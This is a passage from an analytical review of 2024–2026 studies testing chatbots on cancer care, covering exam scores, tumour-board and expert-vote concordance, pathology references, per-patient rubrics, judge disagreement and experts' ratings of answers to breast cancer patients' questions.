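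The ban on explanations alone probably doesn't account for Qwen's low score. Chen and colleagues didn't measure the ban's effect directly, because they didn't rerun the test with explanations allowed. They cite earlier work in which step-by-step reasoning raised medical accuracy by 15 to 20%. Even if that means percentage points, a 20-point gain would bring Qwen to only 34%.

Chatbots also passed a test despite a ban on explanations in *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support* (2026). Researchers in Hangzhou gave five chatbots 100 questions from a preparation book for China's intermediate nursing exam, with almost the same instruction: "Provide only the final answer without explanation." DeepSeek scored 93%, ChatGPT 88%, WiseDiag 85%, Spark-Desk (from the company iFlytek) 84% and Qwen 77%, all above the pass mark of 60%. The websites didn't always display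 the chatbots' exact versions, and no nurses took the test for comparison. The questions covered general nursing, such as surgery and paediatrics, and are probably easier than specialist questions on bowel cancer. Still, if a ban on explanations were enough to make chatbots fail, these five should have failed too.

Each colorectal question had four options, according to the Code & Cure podcast episode *The Cancer Exam That AI Failed*, so random guessing would get about 34 of the 137 right. Qwen got 19, and three other models scored nearly as low. Guessing would produce a score as low as Qwen's only about once in a thousand tests. Ignorance alone can't explain this, so something must have led the models to wrong options or led the researchers to mark right answers as wrong.

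Models could score below chance if many questions contained a familiar but wrong answer. For example, when a question specified a short course of radiotherapy, models gave the dose for the more common long course. They also answered that a surgeon should remove three centimetres of the tissue around the rectum below the tumour, instead of five. But errors in the answer key, or in how the researchers recorded the answer letters, would also produce scores below chance. Asking the models the same questions with explanations allowed, and checking the key independently, would show which explanation is right.

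Two other findings need caution. AJMC reports that the six models did not differ significantly, but a standard chi-squared test on the published totals gives p = 0.004, so the researchers may have compared something else, such as scores by topic. They also found that the models missed easy questions as often as hard ones, and took this as a sign of pattern matching without clinical logic, but a faulty answer key would produce the same result.

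The models may still have been reasoning. Vasant Sarathy, an AI researcher and one of the hosts of Code & Cure, points out that commercial chatbots do a lot of hidden work that users can't control, and a prompt may only stop them from showing it. epocrates' *AI chatbots struggle with colorectal cancer questions* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that chatbots make "dangerous clinical errors" under constrained prompts. The test supports a narrower conclusion, that a score can depend enormously on the questions, the prompt and the marking, so 14% is not a sound estimate of what these models know about cancer.

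### From a high score to good advice

One problem with high scores is the *ceiling effect*, the bunching of scores near the top, which probably also affected the 90 knowledge questions. In the study with nine radiologists, ChatGPT-4o mini got every diagnosis and treatment question right but still wasn't significantly better than any group of doctors, because the doctors scored 92% to 94%. When scores are near the top, a few outdated or ambiguous answers in the key can also decide which model comes first.

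Harder questions would help with that, but not if the models were trained on them. Training text may include exam questions and their answers. If a model can answer 80% of new questions but has memorized the answers to a quarter of the test, it will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8, or 85%. The extra five points equal Qwen's lead over the radiation oncologist.

The researchers in that study looked for signs of exposure. They searched the internet for their questions and found no matches, and no model reproduced the official explanations word for word. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because they describe the questions as publicly available practice material, and a model can remember an answer without reciting the explanation. They have also published all 562 questions with the answers, which lets others check their work but makes the test less useful for future models. The nursing researchers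 took their questions from a book published in 2025 and say they cannot exclude exposure either.

Seeing test questions in training doesn't guarantee a good score. The BI-RADS questions and their answers come from a published manual, yet most of the models got more than a third of them wrong. A high score on old questions may still be inflated, but measuring by how much would require testing the models on new ones.

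Altering old exam questions takes less work than writing new ones. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes a set of over 38,000 exam questions, with altered versions for 68% of them. In some, the researchers replace the right option with "None of the answers is correct". A model that has only memorized the right answer can't select it, and one that always picks the most plausible option will pick a wrong one. In others, the researchers remove the options.

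Removing the options also makes the test more like real use, because a patient who asks a chatbot about a lump doesn't supply four possible answers. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered 2,576 medical questions with and without the options, and average accuracy was 31.3 percentage points lower without them. The drop was significant for every model. Guessing can't explain all of it, because guessing among four options adds at most 25 points, and only for a model that knows nothing. Unless free-text answers were marked much more strictly, the models must also have been recognizing answers they couldn't produce. Models with extra medical training relied on the options more than general models did, and small models looked closer to large ones with the options than they were.

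An exam question also includes all the information needed to answer it, whereas a patient may leave out her receptor status. A good adviser would ask about it, but none of these tests gives a model credit for asking.

The nursing study offers a small check on whether exam results carry over to more realistic tasks. The same five chatbots also answered 33 questions about cancer patients in ten clinical scenarios, and two oncology nurses rated the answers for correctness, clarity and conciseness. DeepSeek came first again, but ChatGPT fell from second place to joint last and Qwen rose from last to second. Most of this reshuffling could be chance, because the nurses agreed only moderately (weighted kappas of 0.45 to 0.52) and only DeepSeek and ChatGPT differed significantly. Even so, the changes in rank are a reason not to choose a chatbot for a good exam score or reject one for a mediocre score.

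## Clinical cases judged against doctors' decisions

Researchers who test a model on clinical cases have to choose what to compare its answers with, because patient records, unlike exam questions, don't come with an answer key. The same treatment plan can be rated excellent or poor depending on that choice.

### From a patient's record to a score

Researchers usually turn a patient's record into a *vignette*, a short description in a standard format. Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, wrote one for each of 86 patients who had breast cancer surgery at a centre in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. The vignettes gave the patient's age, the tumour's position, size, stage and receptors, and any earlier treatment, but left out anything the doctors learned only from the operation. GPT-5.5 received each vignette in a new conversation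 and was told to act as a breast surgeon on a tumour board. It made eight decisions about each patient and could not ask questions.

People do much of the work before a chatbot receives a case, as they do with an exam question. Doctors examine the patient and order the tests, and the researchers select the relevant facts.

Researchers then compare the answer with one of four kinds of reference:

| Reference | What a match shows | What it doesn't show |
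|---|---|---|
| Treatment guideline | The plan follows published recommendations | That the plan suits this particular patient |
| Tumour board's decision | One team that knew the patient chose the same | That the team was right, or that another hospital would agree |
| Expert vote | The answer is the most popular one among specialists | That the most popular answer is right |
| Known diagnosis, usually from pathology | The model named the right disease | Which treatment is best |

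### Older plans and newer guidelines

Li and colleagues compared plans for 213 patients in Inner Mongolia using two of these references. Three blinded experts gave DeepSeek V3.1 an average score of 4.91 out of 5, ChatGPT-5 4.65 and the hospital's oncologists 3.82. All the differences were statistically significant.

The design favoured the chatbots, so this result doesn't mean that they plan treatment better than oncologists. The patients entered the study between January 2022 and October 2024, but the chatbots wrote their plans in October 2025, and the experts judged all of the plans by the 2025 editions of the Chinese, American and European guidelines. An oncologist who followed the 2022 guidelines could therefore lose points for not prescribing a drug that they didn't yet recommend. The experts also gave credit for supportive care and warnings about risks. The prompt asked the chatbots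 for precautions, while the oncologists' plans came from ordinary hospital records, where doctors may leave out what their colleagues already know.

Li and colleagues also measured concordance between the plans, in five grades. In the second-highest grade, for example, the main drugs are the same but doses, cycles or minor details differ. Combining some grades gives:

| Plans compared | At least 60% consistent | 30–59% | Under 30% |
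|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| DeepSeek and oncologist | 24% | 44% | 32% |
| ChatGPT and oncologist | 23% | 38% | 39% |

The experts rated DeepSeek's plans nearly perfect, but fewer than a quarter largely matched what the hospital did. DeepSeek would have appeared to do badly if its plans were judged only on agreement with the oncologists. The chatbots' agreement with each other is also weak evidence that they were right, since both probably learned from many of the same guidelines and papers.

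The lowest grade, under 5%, applies when two plans have completely different strategies and one contains a fundamental error, such as a HER2 drug for a HER2-negative tumour. DeepSeek's and the oncologists' plans received this grade for 24 patients. If the experts gave fundamentally wrong plans no more than 2 points, DeepSeek's average score means that at most about six of its plans were fundamentally wrong. In that case, either the oncologists made most of these errors or the graders used the category more loosely than its definition allows.

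Li and colleagues report that agreement between chatbots and oncologists fell sharply as the disease advanced, but their counts don't support this. DeepSeek's agreement with the oncologists was below 30% for 33% of patients in stage I, 31% in stage II, 39% in stage III and 36% in stage IV. The reported odds ratio of 4.7 for each further stage would raise the 33% in stage I to about 98% by stage IV. They also point to practical constraints in stage IV, such as cost. Cost may well explain some of the differences, but this study is poor evidence that chatbots do worse in late-stage disease.

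DeepSeek also scored higher when the same two versions planned treatment for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. In *DeepSeek-V3.1和ChatGPT-5在结直肠癌肝转移多学科团队诊疗中的应用比较*, four tumour board experts scored them on six invented cases and gave DeepSeek 4.27 out of 5 and ChatGPT 4.08. The gap was much larger on radiotherapy, at 4.55 to 3.38. The comparison didn't include doctors' plans, so it doesn't help explain the oncologists' low scores.

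### Agreement with a tumour board

In the Romanian study, GPT-5.5 matched the reference on 625 of 688 decisions, or 90.8%:

| Decision | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Hormone therapy | 100% |
| Radiotherapy | 100% |
| Targeted drugs and immunotherapy | 100% |
| Surgery on the lymph nodes under the arm | 93.0% |
| Lumpectomy or mastectomy | 87.2% |
| Chemotherapy before surgery | 83.7% |
| Oncoplastic surgery (reshaping the breast while removing the tumour) | 82.6% |
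| Breast reconstruction | 80.2% |

The three perfect scores mostly show that GPT-5.5 can find and apply a guideline, which is useful but easier than independently reaching the same decision as a tumour board. Dindelegan and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to follow international guidelines and let it search the web. They compared its surgical answers with the operations that the surgeons performed. For drugs and radiotherapy, they based the reference answers on international guidelines, and the coordinating breast surgeon confirmed them.

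The vignettes didn't include menopausal status, which affects which hormone drug a woman should take. So GPT-5.5's perfect score for hormone therapy probably means that it correctly identified who needed the therapy, rather than that it chose the right drug each time.

Chemotherapy before surgery was an exception to the high agreement on drugs. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the reference for 14 of the 86 patients, even though the vignettes had a field for treatment already received before surgery, which should have made the answer easier to guess.

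Some disagreement about surgery was unavoidable. The vignettes didn't include what the patient wanted, and two women with identical tumours may reasonably make different choices about reconstruction. Surgeons also differ in which techniques they can perform well.

Agreement on individual decisions also overstates agreement on whole plans. If mismatches on the eight decisions were independent, GPT-5.5 would match the entire reference plan for about 45% of patients (0.872 × 0.826 × 0.930 × 0.802 × 0.837). Mismatches probably cluster in difficult cases, so the true share may be higher, but it must be well below 90.8% unless a few patients account for nearly all the mismatches.

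### Questions that divide the experts

At the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference, specialists vote on treatment questions for which the evidence is weak or contradictory. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 81 multiple-choice questions from the March 2025 conference. Between 61 and 69 experts had voted on each question. The researchers told the models to use only evidence published before March 2025 and asked each question once. They found no references to the conference in the answers.

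The models chose the panel's most popular answer 54% to 64% of the time, depending on the model, compared with about 30% for random guessing. On questions with at least three options, they chose one of the panel's two most popular answers 77% to 89% of the time. On the 15 questions with only two options, they agreed with the panel 65% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Their 43% agreement on questions with five or more options is better evidence of knowledge, because guessing would give 19%.

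The models agreed with the panel more often when the experts agreed with one another. Oseledchyk and colleagues measured consensus on a scale where 0 is what an even split would give and 100 is a unanimous vote:

consensus strength = 100 × (share voting for the top answer − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of options. If 60% of the experts choose the same answer out of four, the consensus strength is 100 × (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 47. Each extra point raised the odds of a match by about 4%, so a question 25 points higher had roughly 2.7 times the odds. The models matched the panel less than half the time where consensus was weak and 75% to 100% of the time where it was nearly unanimous.

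The researchers conclude that the models amplify the prevailing evidence. This is plausible, but low agreement is also expected on a question that divides the panel. If 35% of the panel chose the most common answer, most of the panel would disagree with it too.

One case shows how this scoring works:

1. The question describes a patient with four cancerous lymph nodes under the arm and an intermediate Recurrence Score. This score comes from Oncotype, a gene test on the tumour that helps doctors decide whether chemotherapy is worthwhile.
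2. Models recommended chemotherapy after surgery. They argued that RxPONDER, a trial in which many women could safely skip it, had not tested patients like this one. (The trial enrolled women with one to three cancerous nodes.)
3. The reference was the panel's most popular answer, which was different.
4. Each model that recommended chemotherapy therefore scored zero on this question. If chemotherapy was the panel's second choice, the same answer would count as a match on the looser measure.
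5. Oseledchyk, a breast oncologist, then read the models' reasons and classed the disagreement as "positive", meaning that the models had made a good point.

Oseledchyk reviewed all 40 questions on which at most two of the four models gave answers that matched the panel's. On 18 questions the models' answers missed or misread evidence, on 14 they were a defensible alternative, and on 8 they raised a valid point. Nine of the 18 errors concerned CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that stop cancer cells from dividing. On seven questions, no answer mentioned NATALEE, an important trial of one of these drugs, although one model used its results correctly elsewhere.

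These categories depend on one doctor's opinion, and another doctor might have put the chemotherapy case in a different group. The review also left out the 41 questions on which at least three models matched the panel, so it couldn't find cases where those models gave the panel's answer for bad reasons.

No model was clearly best. After adjustment for the questions, Gemini ranked first for matching the panel's top choice but last when its second choice also counted. Only one gap between Gemini and GPT-5 was significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

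### When pathology gives the answer

Judging models against a diagnosis confirmed under the microscope avoids some of these problems. In *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, Jinqi Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reports from patients at two Chinese hospitals, including 108 who had a breast MRI scan and then surgery. Three models read the radiologist's description of the scan, in Chinese, and wrote the conclusion. Pathology from the operation provided the correct diagnosis.

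| | Exact disease | Benign or malignant |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.8% | 77.8% |
| Radiologists | 60.2% | 91.7% |

DeepSeek was better than the radiologists at naming the disease, though not significantly, and worse at telling cancer from benign lumps. The scoring rules explain much of this reversal. Many breast radiologists give only a BI-RADS category and leave the pathologist to name the disease. Jinqi Zhang and colleagues counted such reports as wrong on the exact disease but used the category to decide whether the radiologist had called the lump benign or malignant. In at least 34 cases, the radiologists judged correctly whether the lump was cancer but received no credit for the diagnosis.

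Of the 108 patients, 76 had cancer, so a program that always answered "malignant" would score 70.4%. DeepSeek was only eight percentage points better than that at judging whether a patient had cancer. After correction for multiple comparisons, only GPT-4o was significantly worse than the radiologists, but all three models were given a radiologist's findings from the scan. DeepSeek identified the exact disease in 73 patients without their history and laboratory results, and in 71 with them.

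*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* also found that doctors were better than models at spotting errors in written breast ultrasound reports. Senior physicians detected basic errors with 75% accuracy, junior physicians with 58%, open-source models with 42% and commercial models with 43%. The models scored higher at recommending follow-up. The comparison with doctors used only 30 cases per task.

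### A scoring guide for each patient

Developers can't tell what went wrong from a single grade for a whole plan. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models* (Wei-Wei Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test with a separate scoring guide for each patient. The test covers nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose, and uses the records of 405 patients from two cancer centres.

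The researchers divided care into six phases, from the first tests to follow-up, and showed the models only what doctors knew at each point. They wrote templates for what a good answer needs in each phase, then filled them in with each patient's details. This produced 17,688 criteria for 941 decision points, or about 19 each. The criteria cover whether the decision is right and whether the model used the available evidence, judged the patient's condition correctly, invented anything or broke a safety rule.

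Thirty models scored between 56.8 and 94.7 out of 100 for their decisions on diagnosis, but only 8.9 to 56.0 on staging. Their mistakes in staging were mostly wrong decisions, whereas during the first tests and follow-up they more often left out something necessary. GPT-5.1 ranked first in four of the six phases, Gemini 3.1 in staging, and GPT-5.6-Luna in dealing with the side effects of treatment.

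The low staging scores in nasopharyngeal cancer matter for breast cancer too, although the staging rules differ. Li and colleagues gave the chatbots details of each patient's stage, and the vignettes in the Romanian study included the stage where the records did. Both tests therefore mostly left out working out the stage, which models did very poorly in nasopharyngeal cancer.

Wei-Wei Zhang and colleagues also varied the wording of their prompts. A broad, open request lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models. A detailed checklist raised it, but the answers then contained more unsupported statements and broke more safety rules. A model may therefore score higher on a carefully worded case than it would if a busy doctor typed one line.

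### How the judge affects the winner

Experts can disagree widely about the same answer. In *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, four neurologists scored plans for a complicated case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. One gave ChatGPT's plan 12 points out of 20 and another gave it 18. Both gave its main diagnosis 3 out of 5, but one gave its plan for monitoring the patient 2 and the other gave it 5.

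In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians who compared the same two AI answers agreed on the better one about three times out of four. Agreement was much lower among the five clinicians in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*. The reliability of a single clinician's rating was 0.11, where 1 is perfect, and averaging all five raised it only to 0.38. By the formula that gives 0.38 for five clinicians, about 25 would be needed to reach 0.75. The five still clearly favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranking it first 63% of the time.

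When two models score closely, such disagreements can change which one ranks higher. In *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, trainee doctors scored Claude 4.5 Sonnet highest for answers to orthopaedic patients (0.94 against 0.91 for GPT-5), while senior doctors narrowly preferred GPT-5 (0.97 against 0.96).

Results from small groups of judges can also show differences that don't exist. Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, asked 52 physicians to rank answers and found that Meta AI slightly beat GPT-4.0 in Europe, but the European result came from one physician, who ranked the answers to three questions.

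The Beijing Friendship Hospital trial is a larger example. Its doctors and AI judges ranked different models first on real cases from seven departments, including oncology. *Beijing Daily* names neither winner and gives no scores, so it is unclear whether the models were nearly tied or far apart. The missing scores also make it difficult to check whether the AI judges' reliance on standard answers explains the disagreement.

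AI judges also differ in how they score the same answers. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), three judges used the same scoring guide. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average of 74%, GPT-5 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 57%. On another set, GPT-5 gave the highest average, 80%. Researchers therefore can't correct for a judge's low scores by adding a fixed number of points.

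Judges may be too lenient, especially with bad answers. In *CLExEval* (2026), even the strictest AI judge passed nearly half of the answers that human experts agreed were failures. The most lenient judge was a model specialized in medicine. The researchers also warn that fluent, well-organized text can make a model seem more capable than it is. This risk applies to human judges too.

### Agreement and outcomes

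Even with perfect judges, a model's agreement with doctors would not show how much its advice benefits patients. Suppose a tumour board makes the best decision for 90% of its patients, and a model agrees with the board for 90%. The model is right for 80% of patients if it differs only where the board was right, but for all of them if it differs only where the board was wrong and chooses correctly each time. Dindelegan and colleagues also warn that neither a match nor a mismatch proves whether a decision is correct.

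None of these studies measured patient outcomes, which are the only way to settle this question. The patients had already received their treatment, and nobody changed it because of a model's answer. A proper test would randomly assign patients to doctors with or without the model's help and count recurrences, deaths and side effects. For breast cancer, such a trial would be slow and expensive. If 10% of patients normally relapse within five years and the model could reduce that to 8%, the trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers rely on concordance with doctors' decisions largely because it takes only a few weeks to measure.

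There is little reason to assume that good scores lead to better outcomes. Chen Xiuyuan, a chest surgeon at Peking University People's Hospital, told 第一财经 in November 2026 about a study in Uganda, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which patients did no better when AI worked fully automatically. Chen said it was hard to tell whether the model or the people using it were responsible. Chen also said that when doctors and AI work together, a doctor may read a few hundred characters of advice, but an answer of several thousand has almost no practical value in a clinic, however complete it is.

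## Experts' ratings of answers to patients' questions

Patients' questions about breast cancer rarely have one right answer, and no tumour board has decided how to reply to them. Experts therefore score the answers, as they did for the 20 patient concerns in the September 2026 comparison.

### An early test in Chinese

In *Assessing the performance of large language models (LLMs) in answering medical questions*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT, ERNIE Bot and ChatGLM 60 questions about breast cancer. Two senior oncologists wrote the questions, most of which patients often ask. The researchers entered each question in Mandarin in a new conversation. Two oncologists then graded the answers against the CSCO guidelines without knowing which model had written them, and a third resolved any disagreements.

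| Grade | ChatGPT | ERNIE Bot | ChatGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 40 | 34 | 35 |
| Correct but inadequate | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Partly right, partly wrong | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Completely incorrect | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unanswered | 0 | 0 | 1 |

ChatGPT's lead was not statistically significant. Piao and colleagues published the grade for every question, so the chatbots can be compared question by question. ChatGPT alone got the top grade on ten questions and ERNIE Bot alone on four, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The versions were GPT-3.5-Turbo, ERNIE Bot 2.2.3 and ChatGLM 2.0, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

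On average, the models gave comprehensive answers to 88% of the questions on prevention, 83% on follow-up, 60% on diagnosis and only 44% on treatment. Many of the treatment questions were about specialist details such as radiation doses, and three described individual patients in medical-record shorthand.

The figure for diagnosis is low because of three questions, which asked what BI-RADS 2a, 4d and 7 mean on an ultrasound report. All nine "completely incorrect" answers were to these questions. None of these categories exists, since BI-RADS runs from 0 to 6 and only category 4 has subdivisions, 4A to 4C. The models presumably explained them as if they were real, when they should have told the patient to check the report. Without these three questions, the figure for diagnosis would be 75%.

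The grading scale also has a flaw. Piao and colleagues numbered the grades from 1 to 5 in the order of the table and compared averages, so an unanswered question counted as worse than a completely wrong answer. For a patient, the reverse is usually true. Only one answer fell into that category, so the flaw hardly affected the results. Piao and colleagues also write that only ChatGPT showed human compassion, but the graders had no scale for compassion.

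### What a faulty answer looks like

One question came from a newly diagnosed woman who asked whether to choose breast-conserving or radical surgery. ChatGPT replied that radical surgery can ensure the removal of all the cancer cells in her body. The graders marked this answer partly wrong.

No operation can guarantee that, because cancer cells may already have spread beyond the breast and armpit tissue that surgeons remove. This is one reason many patients need drugs after surgery. The mistake also matters for the decision she is asking about, because it makes the larger operation look like a guarantee. Since other parts of the answer were correct, she would have had little reason to doubt this one.

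Other answers got the same grade for much smaller faults. In a reply about targeted drugs, ChatGPT listed tamoxifen, which is a hormone drug. A patient who believed this would be wrong only about the type of drug. ChatGLM advised a woman with calcifications on her mammogram to have a mammogram. Piao and colleagues count this as a mistake, but a different grader might have accepted it, because radiologists sometimes take magnified mammograms of calcifications.

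Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as a Consulting Hotline for Patients With Breast Cancer*, asked GPT-4 in Chinese how to care for an infusion port, a small chamber under the skin through which nurses give chemotherapy. The answer used the word 港口, which means a harbour. Liu and colleagues worry that patients could misunderstand how to care for the port.

### How researchers run these tests

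Most later studies roughly follow Piao and colleagues' procedure but differ at every step, starting with where the questions come from.

Doctors don't always know what patients worry about. Liu and colleagues surveyed patients with breast cancer to find their most important concerns. The resulting 15 questions include one about the total cost of treatment in China. Yilmaz Bozok and colleagues searched Google and YouTube in Turkish and read the frequently asked questions pages of health institutions. Their 40 questions include whether breast cancer is contagious and whether deodorant causes it.

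A comparison of five Chinese chatbots used 100 questions about lymphoedema, a swelling of the arm that can follow breast cancer treatment. The questions came from LLMs, group discussions and expert opinion. Questions from LLMs are probably clearer and more complete than those a worried person types, and so easier to answer well.

*Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication* (2026) has by far the largest collection, with 4,643 questions from public medical datasets. But 71% come from a dataset built on research paper abstracts, and only 19% from two websites where people ask about their own medical problems. The study is therefore weaker evidence about patients' questions than you would expect from its size.

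To query the models, Yilmaz Bozok and colleagues created new accounts, used private browsing, started a new session for each question and gave no instructions beyond the question. Liu and colleagues told each model to answer as a breast cancer specialist. Instructions can greatly affect the answers. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (2026), a prompt based on experts' advice, which few patients would write themselves, stopped a model from inventing details of local services and straying into medical management.

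Researchers also differ in how they score repeated answers. Liu and colleagues asked each question twice and, if the answers were inconsistent, counted the poorer one. Hajjo, Sabbah and Bardaweel (2026), in *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, collected six answers to each question from each model and averaged the scores. A model that is usually excellent but occasionally poor would do better with averaging.

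To blind the raters, Yilmaz Bozok and colleagues put the answers in anonymized booklets. They gave raters the second booklet at least a week after they had finished the first, to keep them from remembering the earlier answers. If each booklet held one model's answers, as seems likely, the gap also meant that a rater who had become stricter by the second week would have marked down only one of the models. A rater's opinion of a whole booklet could also have affected the scores for individual answers. All four surgeons gave all 40 of ChatGPT's answers a perfect score for avoiding unnecessary detail.

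### Which chatbot came first

The main results are:

| Questions | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60, in Chinese (published 2024) | 3 oncologists | No significant difference between ChatGPT, ERNIE Bot and ChatGLM |
| 15 from patients, in Chinese (2025) | 13 members of a breast cancer team | GPT-4 ahead of ERNIE Bot 4.0 on accuracy and practicality |
| 40, in Turkish (2026) | 4 surgeons | GPT-5 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three scales |
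| 10, each asked six times (2026) | 3 reviewers | DeepSeek-V3 ahead of ChatGPT-4.0 on accuracy only |
| 50 on breast and cervical cancer (2026) | 2 experts | Llama 3 first of eight models on all 11 scales |
| 100 on lymphoedema, in Chinese | 5 nursing experts | Doubao first on quality and accuracy, level with Qwen on completeness |

The surgeons in the Turkish study gave ChatGPT a median of 4.75 out of 5 for accuracy and Gemini 4.25. The medians for clarity were also 4.75 and 4.25, and those for avoiding unnecessary detail were 5.00 and 4.50. Averaging the three scales gives overall medians of 4.83 and 4.33. All these differences were statistically significant. ChatGPT's answers averaged 170 words and Gemini's 244, and ChatGPT's answer was shorter for 35 of the 40 questions. When asked whether men can get breast cancer, ChatGPT wrote 138 words and Gemini 514.

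The result for DeepSeek is less reliable. It scored 6.25 for accuracy on a seven-point scale, while ChatGPT scored 5.95 (p = 0.04). DeepSeek also scored slightly higher on completeness, clarity, depth and agreement with an expert answer, but not significantly so. Hajjo and colleagues ran these five tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Under Holm's method, the smallest of five p-values must be at most 0.01, so the lead in accuracy would no longer be significant. They also don't mention hiding from the reviewers which model wrote each answer.

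In the same study, DeepSeek cited 268 different sources and ChatGPT cited 45. The experts judged about 82% of DeepSeek's sources and 64% of ChatGPT's to be reliable. DeepSeek cited research papers more often, while ChatGPT relied on large American medical organizations and health websites. Some of DeepSeek's links didn't work.

*Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication* compares five general models with three that have extra medical training. All eight are free to download and small enough for a clinic to run on a single graphics card. Two experts scored 50 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 3. For accuracy, the general models Llama 3 and Gemma scored 2.92 and 2.70, while the medical models MedAlpaca, Meditron and BioMistral scored 1.48, 1.35 and 1.18. BioMistral and MedAlpaca were among the easiest to read, but their low accuracy makes them of little use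 to patients.

These ratings aren't enough to conclude that medical training makes models worse. Llama 3 and Gemma were the newest general models, and the older general models did poorly, as the medical ones did. Mistral, the model BioMistral's developers started from, scored only 1.48. The researchers also set Llama 3 to always choose the most likely next word, but had the other seven models choose with some randomness, which can introduce mistakes. Gemma did well despite this randomness, so the settings can't explain all the differences in ratings, but they may explain Llama 3's lead over Gemma.

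In the lymphoedema study, the experts rated all five models fairly well. Doubao scored significantly higher than every other model on overall quality and accuracy. Doubao and Qwen scored higher than the other three on completeness. DeepSeek's and ERNIE's answers were the shortest.

### Why the leaders differ

ChatGPT came first in the Turkish study, where surgeons read answers by GPT-5, and second to DeepSeek in the study by Hajjo and colleagues, which used the much older ChatGPT-4.0. DeepSeek's win over the older model is very weak evidence of how it would do against the newer one.

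Which chatbot scores higher can also depend on the questions asked. *Evaluating AI-generated patient education materials for endometrial cancer surgery* compares ChatGPT and DeepSeek on cancer of the lining of the womb. On the DISCERN questionnaire, ChatGPT scored higher on planning the operation (59.8 to 57.2), while DeepSeek scored higher on preparing for it (57.7 to 55.5) and on care afterwards (59.3 to 50.3). All three differences were significant. In *ChatGPT vs. Gemini*, a study of information around surgery, raters scored Gemini's answers in discussions with patients as more accurate than ChatGPT's (3.33 to 3.15), the reverse of the Turkish result.

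The choice of scales may affect the ratings most directly. The Turkish surgeons took marks off for unnecessary detail, which favoured ChatGPT's short answers. The nursing experts in the lymphoedema study gave marks for completeness, and DeepSeek and ERNIE, which gave the shortest answers, scored lower on it than Doubao and Qwen. Hajjo and colleagues had their reviewers reward both completeness and depth. A 500-word answer on whether men can get breast cancer might score poorly on the Turkish surgeons' scale but well on the other two.

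The raters' backgrounds also differ, with surgeons scoring the Turkish answers and nurses scoring the Chinese answers on lymphoedema. Nurses suit that subject because much of the advice concerns daily care of the arm, but they may value practical instructions more than surgeons would.

Because of these differences, the studies can't be combined into one ranking. For instance, no study compared Doubao with GPT-5, and they can't be compared indirectly through DeepSeek or ERNIE because the versions tested differ or are unknown. The 2026 results show at most that several current chatbots write answers that experts rate highly, and that a good general model can beat a weaker medical one.

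### When raters disagree

A panel's average can hide the fact that only one member saw a difference. The Turkish study reports each surgeon's scores separately, with these p-values for ChatGPT's lead:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Avoiding unnecessary detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.52 | 0.84 | <0.001 |
| Rater 2 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Rater 3 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Rater 4 | 0.03 | 0.38 | <0.001 |

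All four surgeons found Gemini's answers more padded. Three of the four saw no significant difference in clarity, and the panel's significant result (p = 0.005) depends heavily on Rater 2. With a different surgeon in that place, the researchers might have reported that the two chatbots were equally clear. They give no statistic for agreement between the raters. Similarly, in the study on endometrial cancer, one of three raters gave ChatGPT a clear lead on planning the operation (64.6 to 57.1), while the other two saw no significant difference.

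Researchers who do measure agreement often use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, so 1 means that none of the variation comes from the raters. In the lymphoedema study, the ICC was 0.594, which the researchers call moderate. Liu and colleagues report 0.878 for accuracy and call it excellent.

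These two numbers may be closer than they look. An ICC can describe either a single rater or the steadier average of the whole panel. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability R of the average of k raters is:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If both published intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) describe panel averages, a single nursing expert in the lymphoedema study would have a reliability of only 0.23, and a single member of Liu's panel 0.36. Liu and colleagues had 13 raters, and the lymphoedema study had five. Five raters as reliable as Liu's would reach 0.73, so about half of the gap between "moderate" and "excellent" would come from panel size. If the lymphoedema study's 0.594 instead describes a single nurse, the average of all five would have a reliability of 0.88, and Doubao's lead would rest on much more reliable scores. Papers should state whether an ICC describes one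 rater or the panel average.

Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. The two experts who scored the eight small models had weighted kappas of 0.53 to 0.82, depending on the scale. Some of those models were good and others very poor, and experts can agree on such large differences more easily than on the smaller ones among the mostly good answers in the Turkish study.

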